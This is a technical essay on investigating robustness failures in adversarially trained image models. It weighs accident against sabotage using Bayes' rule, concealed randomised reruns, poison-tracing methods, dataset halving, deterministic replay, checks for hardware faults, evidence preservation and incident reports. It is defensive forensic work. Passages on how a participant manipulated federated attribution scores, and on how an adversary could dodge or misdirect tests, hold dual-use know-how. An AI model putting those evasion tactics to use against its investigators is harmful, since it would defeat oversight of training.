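Published counts of unstable TRADES runs can supply numbers for Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points above its accuracy against Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, with β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, they saw this in all ten runs at a batch size of 128, in seven of ten at 256 and in none of ten at 512.

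The calculation needs two further numbers, and both are assumptions for illustration. One is a 1% probability of an attack before anyone saw the pattern, and the other is a 90% chance that an attack would produce it. To estimate the harmless rate h, add one to the number of unstable runs and one to the number of stable runs. No unstable runs in ten then gives 1/12, or 8.3%, instead of an unrealistic zero. Bayes' rule gives

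> P(attack after the pattern) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × h)

| Batch size | Unstable harmless runs | Estimated harmless rate | Probability of attack, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10 of 10 | 91.7% | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| 256 | 7 of 10 | 66.7% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 512 | 0 of 10 | 8.3% | 9.8% | 54.5% |

The pattern barely changes the odds of an attack at a batch size of 256 but raises them considerably at 512. Even at 512, an attack remains unlikely unless the team already had reason to suspect one. With a prior probability of 1%, the pattern at 512 raises the probability of an attack to 9.8%, or to 5.7% if only half of all attacks produce the pattern.

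The estimate at 512 is also uncertain because it comes from only ten runs. If the true rate of instability in harmless runs were 26%, which those ten runs don't rule out, the probability of attack would be 3.4%, compared with 48% if the rate were 1%. Under the add-one rule, the team would need 108 harmless runs, none of them unstable, before the pattern implied a 50% probability of attack.

The rate of instability without an attack must come from comparable training. Li and colleagues obtained the figures in the table with a constant learning rate. When they lowered the learning rate during training, none of three runs at a batch size of 256 was unstable. Using that result instead of seven in ten would raise the probability of an attack from 1.3% to 4.3%. On Tiny-ImageNet, all three runs with a constant learning rate were unstable.

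Incomplete records can make harmless failures look too rare. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team counted sudden jumps in the loss during the training of six language models, including stretches it discarded when it returned to an earlier checkpoint. In the first phase of its largest run, 184 of 267 jumps (69%) were in discarded stretches. Someone who looked only at the history of the finished model would have missed them. A team that deletes its failed runs will similarly underestimate how often ordinary failures happen, and so overestimate the probability of an attack.

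### An adversary who notices the test

The calculations so far assume that nobody reacts to the experiments. A persistent adversary may notice a series of reruns and not interfere with them, in which case whatever the team changed would appear to have fixed the failure. The adversary could also interfere only with runs that use a certain supplier's images, so that the team blames the supplier.

Undisclosed random assignment makes both tactics harder. The team prepares ten runs with neutral names and identical settings, and puts them in the ordinary queue. It then uses random numbers from a source it trusts to choose which five will use the suspect data, and hides the list from everyone who could interfere with the runs. An adversary who sabotages five runs without knowing the assignment has one chance in 252 of hitting exactly the five with the suspect data, so the exact test remains valid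 despite the interference.

The same draw can also assign runs to machines. Twenty runs give five for each combination of old or replacement data with old or trusted machines. If the data and the machines act separately, all twenty runs can be used to test each cause, comparing ten runs against ten.

Secrecy works better against people than against software, because a malicious add-on may recognise the images themselves, whatever the run is called. The team therefore also needs some runs without the old software. Random assignment also can't expose an adversary who stops interfering during the test. If 60% of earlier runs failed, the probability of ten healthy test runs by luck alone is about one in 10,000. But a harmless change introduced by the test could also explain that result, just as Pan's extra measurements changed which seeds collapsed. Assigning the data secretly in routine production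 runs, and scoring those runs later, avoids revealing that a test is under way. Clinical trials use concealed random assignment for similar reasons, but nobody appears to have tried it against a saboteur of adversarial training.

### Location and intent

Suppose all five runs on the suspect data fail and all five on the replacement data are healthy. The p-value of 1/252 is strong evidence that the data matters. But it doesn't change the relative odds of accident and sabotage, because a folder mislabelled by mistake would give the same ten results as one mislabelled on purpose.

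A difference between machines has the same limitation. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of two language models, describes checks that compare hashes, or short numerical fingerprints, to catch silent errors. The checks exposed both defective graphics processors and bugs in the training software, such as processes that interfered with one another's data. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues traced 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses in one month to errors in users' code and the other 21 to problems with the infrastructure. A saboteur could produce the same symptom by imitating either of these ordinary causes.

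## Tracing the cause to data, code or machines

If replacing one data source makes a failure disappear, the team still has to find the images that caused it, perhaps a few hundred in a million, before it can investigate how they got there. Likewise, a rerun can show that the fault is in the code or the machines without identifying the faulty line or processor.

### Estimating the influence of one image

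The direct way to measure an image's effect is to train with and without it. For CIFAR-10 that would take 50,000 extra training runs, so influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. If n is the number of training images and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, removing training image z changes the loss on test image t by about

> (1/n) × (gradient of t's loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of z's loss)

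The last two factors, divided by n, estimate how far the weights would move without z. Multiplying by the gradient of t's loss converts that movement into a change in loss on t. If the result is negative, the model would do better on t without z, so z may have contributed to the failure.

The estimate assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss and would move only slightly, which is doubtful for deep networks. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with a planted backdoor, where its precision and recall in identifying poisoned images were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

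In adversarial training, the attack's alterations change whenever the weights do. H would have to include that effect, but the ordinary formula leaves it out. Poisoned images also tend to work as a group, so each one may have little influence even though together they change the model's behaviour.

### Halving the dataset

A team can search for groups by retraining. Suppose a dataset has eight folders, A to H, and the team has a clean copy of each. In every test, it trains on the original version of some folders and on clean copies of all the others. If only F is at fault, the search takes three rounds:

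| Round | First half: originals used | Result | Second half: originals used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | Healthy | E, F, G, H | Fails |
| 2 | E, F | Fails | G, H | Healthy |
| 3 | E | Healthy | F | Fails |

Ten rounds would be enough for 1,024 folders. With five training runs per test, the three rounds above take 30 runs.

Now suppose that B and F each contain 100 poisoned images, and that the failure needs at least 150. Training on all the original folders fails, but each half in the first round contains only 100 poisoned images, so both tests are healthy and the search stops. A team that tested only the first half in each round would wrongly blame H, which contains no poisoned images. It would get healthy results for A to D, then for E and F, then for G, and each time conclude that the cause was in the untested half.

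Replacing one folder at a time works in this case, because the failure disappears when the team replaces either B or F. But if D also contained 100 poisoned images, replacing any single folder would leave at least 200, and the failure would persist. The team would then have to try replacing pairs of folders, of which there are 28.

Both halves can also pass by chance, just as they do when two folders act together, because the half containing the faulty folder may happen to train without failing. Suppose the faulty folder causes a failure in five runs out of eight, the rate in Zhang and colleagues' 60-epoch experiment, and clean data never does. With one run per test, the search would get all three rounds right only 24% of the time. With five runs per test, and a half counted as faulty if any run fails, it would do so 98% of the time.

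Experiments in adversarial training provide direct evidence that removing data can reveal its effect. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* removed whole classes, while Tao et al. and Wang et al. removed poisoned images. But the researchers in all three cases knew in advance what to remove, and nobody appears to have published a halving search on an adversarially trained model.

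### Tracing poison from a single error

Shan and colleagues search for groups without retraining from scratch. Their method needs the trained model, the full training set and one input that the model misclassified. It repeats three steps:

1. For each training image, compute the gradient that would push the model towards giving every class the same probability. This approximates how the weights would change if the model had not learned from the image.
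2. Sort the images into two clusters by these gradients.
3. Fine-tune the model to forget one cluster while keeping its predictions on the rest. If the model becomes no less confident in the wrong answer under investigation, discard that cluster as innocent.

The images that remain when the method can discard no more are the suspected poison. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the loss measured against the wrong answer began at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned a poisoned one.

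The table gives some of the results, averaged over 1,000 errors per attack. Precision is the share of flagged images that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned images that the method flagged. The times are for one graphics processor.

| Attack | Dataset | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet: backdoor with false labels | CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 11 |
| BadNet | ImageNet | 99.1 | 99.1 | 143 |
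| Bullseye Polytope: one target, correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 19 |
| Witches' Brew: one target, correct labels | ImageNet | 99.1 | 97.9 | 194 |

In the first row, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. The method would flag about 4,945 of them, along with about 25 clean images. Two or three flagged images are therefore weak evidence against a supplier.

Attempts to evade the method mostly weakened the attack. When Shan and colleagues made the poisoned images in a face-recognition dataset resemble clean ones more closely, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, and the method's precision was still 95.9%.

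The method is harder to apply to a failure pocket. The experiments used ordinary training, and the attacks made the model give a particular wrong answer. As a check, the team also tested the method on 2,000 inputs altered by evasion attacks, including PGD, and on 500 ordinary mistakes, and it correctly attributed none of them to poisoning. But the errors in a failure pocket are often PGD errors too. An alteration aimed at the original model may stop working after almost any change to the weights, so the method might find no poisoning even if poisoned images had made the class fragile.

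A version for failure pockets would have to rerun PGD after each forgetting step and measure robust accuracy on the whole class. Nobody appears to have tested this. The original method assumes that at most half the training data is poisoned and that the attacker has no access to the rest of the training process, so it doesn't cover a malicious software add-on.

### How attribution can blame the wrong participant

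In federated learning, the investigator may never see the data, because each participant trains on its own data and sends only a weight update to a server, which averages the updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding the attackers after a poisoned model is in use. A server can also score each participant by its Shapley value, the average gain in accuracy from adding its update, over the orders in which participants could join.

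Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, manipulated attribution scores in a system with ten participants. The lowest-scoring participant added a small batch of synthetic images to its training data, with labels that its own data lacked. In each round, it adjusted the images so that their gradient had about the same direction and size as a typical honest update.

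On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the participant's share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, and the participant moved from tenth place to second. The shared model's accuracy barely changed, from 76.75% to 77.59%. A defence that discards unusual updates almost never caught the manipulation. In eight other combinations of dataset and network, the participant rose to between fourth and seventh place.

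Some of the extra credit may have been deserved, since the synthetic images filled real gaps in the data. The attack also did more harm in some settings. With a larger network on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 64.45% to 60.07%.

A simpler comparison in the same study is more worrying for an investigator. When the participant trained on false labels instead, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell by 12 points, but the participant rose from tenth place to eighth. An investigator who suspected the lowest scorer would have blamed an honest participant. The scores are also based on average accuracy, which a failure pocket barely affects. Robust accuracy on the affected class would be a more relevant basis for scoring, but Gao and colleagues studied ordinary training and did not test this.

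### Finding the first number that differs

Deterministic replay, the exact repetition of a training step, is the most precise tool for investigating a suspected code fault. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used a compiler that fixes the order of operations, and 15 healthy machines then produced identical results.

The team can run the suspect code and a trusted version from the same checkpoint, with the same images and random seed, and look for the first difference. In adversarial training, its location narrows the search:

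| First difference | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Images or labels in the batch | Data loading, cropping and labelling |
| Random starting point of the attack | Random-number generator |
| Altered images after a PGD step | Attack code, including its budget and step size |
| Loss on identical altered images | Network code or loss function, including class weights |
| Weights after identical gradients | Optimiser and learning-rate schedule |

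Comparing bits can also help with much larger systems. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model training. But two correct programs may round numbers differently, so a tiny mismatch isn't necessarily a fault. The replay must also include the conditions that triggered the failure. For example, if the code gives trucks too little weight in the loss, replaying a batch without trucks will show no difference.

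### Processors that compute wrong values

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes a wrong value without reporting an error. Error-correcting codes protect much of a processor's memory but not its arithmetic circuits.

When several machines train copies of the same model, comparing their weights can reveal a faulty machine. Their gradients differ because they process different images, but their weights should match after the gradients are averaged. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a defective machine that had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, apparently because the network's internal values were smaller then.

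Comparing weights can miss an error that occurs before the averaging, since every machine then receives the same corrupted average. To catch such errors, two machines have to compute a gradient from the same images. Ma and colleagues suggest a spare machine that repeats one other machine's work at each step. If it rotated through 1,000 machines, it would check each one only once every 1,000 steps, so it could miss an occasional fault. Google's system, described in *Gemini 2.5*, instead repeats suspicious steps and compares checksums from each device. It usually finds an intermittently faulty processor within minutes, whereas this could take hours in earlier runs.

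Ma and colleagues measured the damage by training language models on 15 machines that had failed hardware tests and comparing them with models trained on healthy machines. The error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's length. During pre-training, the loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights gradually drifted apart.

They also fine-tuned a language model to answer multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, changing the seed on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers. Training on fourteen of the faulty machines changed no more answers than that. On the fifteenth, the loss rose suddenly near the end of training, and the resulting model had 0% accuracy.

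A faulty processor can act much like a new seed, and could cause a failure that some seeds also cause. A faulty processor is a less likely explanation for a loss of robustness confined to trucks, because training normally spreads each class over all the machines. This argument fails if one machine always receives the same supplier's images.

Hardware faults can also recur. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traces occasional sudden jumps in loss to a single faulty processor. A machine can also develop a fault after passing a health check. Some of the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied were healthy at first and began to fail the tests only after running training jobs.

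In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in two small language models during training. Errors in the values that determine which words the model attends to had only a modest effect on the loss at first, but caused the largest deviations by the end of training. A system that recomputed these values and monitored the rest of the network slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. A ResNet-18 image classifier has no attention values, so the finding about where errors do most harm may not apply to it.

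Close monitoring may hide a fault. Ma and colleagues tested a machine that rarely made errors when they compared results after every part of the network, but produced wrong gradients at every step when they compared results only once per step. They suspect the extra checks left the processor less busy. The once-per-step test also used a model with twice as many layers, which could explain some of the difference.

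All these measurements come from language models trained without adversarial training. PGD-10 training uses ten of the eleven gradient computations for each image for the attack, so most random errors would probably affect the attack and make a few training images slightly easier to classify.

### What records can establish

Finding the faulty images or code doesn't explain how they got there, so the team also needs records. The simplest is a hash of each file, which changes if the file changes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a public series of language-model checkpoints in which the files for several early training steps were identical, although training should have changed the weights. The files loaded normally and had the right size, but comparing their hashes exposed the problem. The team can't tell from hashes alone why a file changed or why two files match.

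Other records say more about people and procedures:

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed data record | The holder of a key vouched for these exact files | Whether the files were sound, and whether someone had stolen the key |
| Access log | Which account read or changed a file, and when | Who was using the account, and why |
| Proof of training | The declared code and data lead to the saved weights | Whether the declared code and data were sound |

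A signed data record combines a file's hash with details such as its supplier, date and processing steps. If the supplier poisoned the images before signing, the signature will still be valid. Shan and colleagues point out that an attacker could also break into the server after a defence has checked the data but before training begins. Comparing hashes as the training program reads the files would close most of that gap. Anyone who can edit an access log can falsify it, so a suspected administrator should not control the only copy.

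One kind of proof of training relies on spot checks. The trainer saves regular checkpoints and records which data came between them, and a verifier then repeats randomly chosen stretches. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 100, a single forged stretch has a 10% chance of being among them. With 50 forged stretches, the chance of repeating at least one is over 99%. The verifier has to allow for rounding differences, so a small manipulation could go undetected. This kind of proof also does not show whether the declared data was poisoned.

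### Evidence of intent

Concluding that a failure was deliberate takes much stronger evidence than suspecting it. If the probability of sabotage starts at 1%, then by Bayes' rule the evidence must be 99 times as likely under sabotage as under an accident to raise it to 50%, and about 1,900 times as likely to raise it to 95%.

Suppose the truck images differ from the supplier's originals by up to 8 at each pixel. A stability attack could cause this, but so could image compression. The team can compress the originals with its usual software. If the result matches the altered files exactly, compression is enough to explain the change. If it doesn't, the team can check whether the changes consistently make the images easier for a model to classify, as a stability attack does. Sharpening and noise removal could have a similar effect, so the team should test those as well.

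Even deliberately altered images may not be sabotage. Photographers can alter their pictures to stop companies from training on them, and a team that collected such pictures from the web would have poisoned data without having been targeted.

In code, a class weight of 0.1 instead of 1 could be a typing error. A rule that applies the lower weight only to trucks, and only when no test is running, would be much harder to write by mistake. Deleted log entries or a false description of the change would add to the suspicion of sabotage. It would also be suspicious if the same person put the fault back after a colleague had removed it, although an automatic tool that restores old settings could do that by accident. A grievance is weak evidence by itself, because most people with one never sabotage anything.

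These clues aren't always independent. An attacker who has stolen an employee's account could use it to change the code and delete the logs, and both clues would wrongly implicate the employee. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also design an error so that their method traces it to an innocent data supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision, and they regard trustworthy records of where data came from as an open problem.

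## Preserving evidence, repairing the model and deciding

Finding out who changed a file and why can take weeks, but the team has to decide what to do with the model much sooner. It should first stop the release, then save everything that might explain the failure, and only then try to repair the model.

### What to save, and in what order

Stopping the release doesn't mean ending the training run. The optimiser's memory and the state of the random-number generators may exist only in the machines' memory until someone saves them, and an exact replay is impossible without them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, recommend collecting evidence in the order in which it will disappear, starting with the processors' memory and ending with the training data. They designed this order for AI systems in use. For a training run, it might look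 like this:

| Order | What to save | How the team could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current weights, weight average, optimiser memory, seeds and random-number states | The run ends or crashes |
| 2 | Access logs, error logs and machine records | The system overwrites old entries |
| 3 | Checkpoints, above all the last healthy one and the first failed one | The training program deletes old checkpoints to save space |
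| 4 | Code, settings and software versions, including those of the attacks | Someone installs an update |
| 5 | Training and validation data, and the order of the batches | Someone corrects or replaces the files |

A seed may not reproduce the data order if the loading software changes, so saving the list of images in each batch is safer. For 49,000 images and 100 epochs, the list takes about 20 megabytes.

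Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, list the traces that AI development leaves behind, including partly processed data, which is easy to overlook. If the truck images are sound before cropping and damaged afterwards, the fault lies in the cropping, not with the supplier. The supplier may also still have the original files, which would be harder for someone inside the company to alter.

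The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises responders to copy the evidence, including the model weights, before they contain an incident. The team should hash each copy, store it where nobody under suspicion can change it, and record who handles it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists returning to a known-safe checkpoint among the possible responses to an incident, but this can wait until the team has copied the failed checkpoint.

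EU law has a similar rule for serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must inform the authorities before it alters an AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A weakness that a team finds before release probably falls outside this rule, but the reason to preserve the evidence is the same.

### Repairs that don't need a diagnosis

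A team can try some repairs before it knows the cause. Pan's repair uses the weight average, which tends to collapse later than the current weights, if at all. At the end of each epoch, the training program measures PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images and applies this rule:

> if (best accuracy so far − current accuracy) > 8 points, replace the weights with their average

The program resets at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets. Pan chose a threshold of 8 points because healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best in 600 epochs, while every observed collapse began with a fall of at least 9.6 points.

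Pan tested the rule on a new single-step method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for unaltered and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four seeds collapsed without the reset, with AutoAttack accuracy of about 7.5%. With the reset, all four seeds stayed robust and averaged 50.45%.

These figures overstate the evidence for the reset, because the rule fired in only one of the four runs. Another seed collapsed without the rule and stayed healthy with it, even though the rule never fired in that run. The reset can't explain that result, but a change in the random numbers might. If the rule made no difference, both collapses would fall among the four unprotected runs by chance 21% of the time. Pan also acknowledges that four healthy runs are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

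A comparison of two runs with the same seed, identical up to epoch 18, is more convincing. With a threshold of 8 points, the reset came in time and AutoAttack accuracy ended at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already begun to deteriorate, and accuracy ended at 7.94%. A threshold of 3 points caused several unnecessary resets in three other runs, but AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 49.90% and 50.54%. Setting the threshold too low therefore seems safer than setting it too high.

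The reset fails when the average isn't robust either. In plain FGSM training, a version of the rule with no limit on resets triggered 68 of them in 100 epochs. The rule also failed in all three seeds of a lower-compute variant of Pan's method with a heavier penalty, where AutoAttack accuracy ended between 5% and 8%. It never triggered a reset in the main runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so their good results aren't evidence that it works.

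*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* adapts two repairs from work on backdoors. The first is the epoch of fine-tuning on unaltered images described earlier. All three runs ended robust when the team fine-tuned the whole network, but all three collapsed again during later training when it fine-tuned only the first few layers.

The second repair adds a penalty to the training loss for each weight w in the convolutional layers. If m is the average size of the weights in a layer, the penalty is approximately

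> exp( |w − m| / m − 10 ) × |w − m|

When a weight differs from m by five times m, the first factor is about 0.007, so the penalty is negligible. When the difference is fifteen times m, the factor is about 148. All three runs stayed robust with this penalty. Clipping the outlying weights was less reliable, because the network could lose robustness again at any time.

Li and colleagues repair gradient masking in TRADES by adding Gaussian noise to training batches. They monitor FOSC, which measures how far an attack is from converging, on the validation images. When it passes a threshold, they add the noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. The noise is meant to cause larger weight updates, which move the network away from weights at which its gradients mislead attacks. They also never select a checkpoint whose FOSC is above the threshold. In one run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102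 and returned to normal after the noise was added at the start of epoch 103. Some unstable runs recover without help, but Li and colleagues compared the same seeds with and without the noise, which makes it less likely that the recovery was spontaneous.

The table gives average AutoAttack accuracy with and without each repair. The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the datasets and budgets differ.

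| Repair | Training | Without repair (%) | With repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to the weight average | Pan's method, CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 29.1 | 50.45 |
| One epoch on unaltered images | FGSM with a random start, CIFAR-10, ε = 16 | 0.00 | 15.11 |
| Penalty on outlying weights | FGSM with a random start, CIFAR-10, ε = 16 | 0.00 | 15.70 |
| Noise when FOSC is high | TRADES, unstable seeds, CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 12.92 | 19.99 |

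Stable TRADES runs reached 20.09% without any repair, so the noise restored almost all the lost robustness.

### What a repair can hide

An automatic reset overwrites the collapsed weights, which an investigator would need for a replay. The training program should therefore save a complete copy before every repair. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a copy of the weights, their average and the optimiser's state takes about 135 megabytes. Even saving one after each of 100 epochs would need only 13 or 14 gigabytes.

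A repair can also hide interference by making poisoned data harmless for the moment. In ordinary training on "unlearnable" images with alterations of up to 4, the weight penalty raised accuracy on clean test images from 17.50% to 86.71%, although every training image was still poisoned. A team that saw such a recovery might blame the failure on instability, close the inquiry and pass the same images to another project.

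The other danger is that a repair restores the monitored score but leaves a localised failure in place. Suppose robust accuracy on one of ten equal-sized classes falls from 50% to zero. This lowers the average by only 5 points, which is not enough to trigger Pan's 8-point rule. If something else triggers the rule, the reset may restore the average without restoring accuracy on that class.

Gradient masking can also make the monitor overestimate robustness. In one of Pan's tests of the reset rule, the selected checkpoint scored 43.2% against PGD-10 on the validation images but only 7.5% against AutoAttack. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD was 0.055, which would have revealed the problem, but the cosine was normal in another collapsed run.

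After any repair, the team should rebuild the whole table of robust accuracy by class and attack, running all four parts of AutoAttack on images that were not used to train the model, trigger the repair or choose the checkpoint. It should also remeasure accuracy on unaltered images, FOSC and the cosine, and retest the original failure pocket with the same random starts. The reference level should come from healthy runs that use the same repair, because a weight penalty may change healthy networks too.

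Since a collapse can return, the team should repeat these measurements at the end of training, and with several new seeds if it plans to use the repair routinely. If it tries many repairs on the same images, it should use new images for the final test.

### When an inquiry pays

Suppose an inquiry costs as much as ten training runs and always catches an attack in time, and a missed attack costs as much as a thousand runs. If the probability of an attack is p, skipping the inquiry costs 1,000p runs on average. The inquiry is worth doing when 1,000p exceeds 10, so when p is above 1%.

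Real inquiries miss some attacks and sometimes lead to false accusations. Let C be the cost of the inquiry, L the cost of a missed attack and d the chance of catching an attack. If there was no attack, let f be the chance of a false accusation and A its cost. The inquiry then pays when

> p > (C + f × A) / (d × L + f × A)

The table uses C = 10, L = 1,000 and A = 500. All these values are assumptions for illustration.

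| Chance of catching an attack | Chance of a false accusation | Inquiry pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 5% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 6.7% |

In the TRADES example, seeing the unstable pattern raised the probability of attack from 1% to 1.3% at a batch size of 256 and to 9.8% at 512. A probability of 9.8% would justify an inquiry in every row of the table, but 1.3% would justify one only if the inquiry were perfect.

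Published incident counts are a poor source for the starting probability of an attack. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. A starting probability of 5% would justify an inquiry in three of the four rows. But the count covers failures that reached the press, not drops in robustness during training, and it would miss any sabotage that nobody discovered.

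The loss from a missed attack is also hard to estimate. For an experimental model that nobody will deploy, it might be 100 runs instead of 1,000, which would raise the threshold for a perfect inquiry from 1% to 10%.

The team can reduce the risk of a false accusation by protecting the training before it blames anyone. It can replace the data, rebuild the machines and restrict everyone's write access without naming a suspect. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing an incident within one or two weeks of resolving it, focusing on weaknesses in the system instead of blame.

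The formula leaves out the benefit of finding accidental faults. Suppose the inquiry has a 30% chance of finding a bug or a mislabelled folder, and that fixing it would save 50 runs. The inquiry would then save 15 runs on average, so it would be worthwhile if it used ten, even if an attack were impossible.

Deciding whether to release the model is separate from finding out why it failed. If the model has to recognise trucks under attack and can't, it isn't ready, whatever the cause.

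### A form of report

The report should keep the finding apart from its explanation, so that readers can accept the measurement while the cause is still uncertain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend stating the confidence and limits of each finding, and keeping the possibility of no attack among the explanations. They present their workflow as a starting point, which nobody has yet evaluated on a large set of real investigations. A report on an invented case might look like this:

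| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | At epoch 60, AutoAttack accuracy on trucks is 22% on 1,000 held-out images. Ten healthy runs scored 45% to 49%. The average over all classes is about 2.5 points lower than in those runs. Confidence: high. |
| Evidence saved | Checkpoints from epochs 55 to 60, seeds, batch lists, code, data and logs, all with hashes. The access logs for the first week are missing. |
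| Explanations excluded | A weak attack on the healthy runs: longer attacks and Square Attack confirm their scores. Bad luck with one seed: all five runs on the supplier's images fail, and none of five on replacement images does (p = 0.4%). A fault confined to the old code or machines: the failure also occurs with trusted code on other machines. Confidence: high. |
| Explanations still open | The supplier or someone in the team changed the images, by accident or on purpose. Confidence in any one of these: low. |
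| Action and remaining risk | The team has stopped the release and is training on replacement images. It has not ruled out a hidden trigger. |
| Next test | Compare the images with the supplier's originals, and check whether ordinary compression reproduces the differences. |

The record should name the test that ruled out each explanation, because some tests are stronger than others. "Ten new seeds were healthy" is more useful than "the failure is not due to chance", since ten runs can miss a failure that affects only some seeds. Similarly, "we found no unauthorised changes in the access logs" is better than "there was no attack", which incomplete logs can't support.

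The team can issue the first version of its internal report before it has settled the open questions. The law firm Latham & Watkins says that EU rules on serious AI incidents allow an incomplete initial report, which the provider supplements later. An internal report can work the same way if the team keeps every version, so that readers can see when the team ruled out an explanation and on what evidence.
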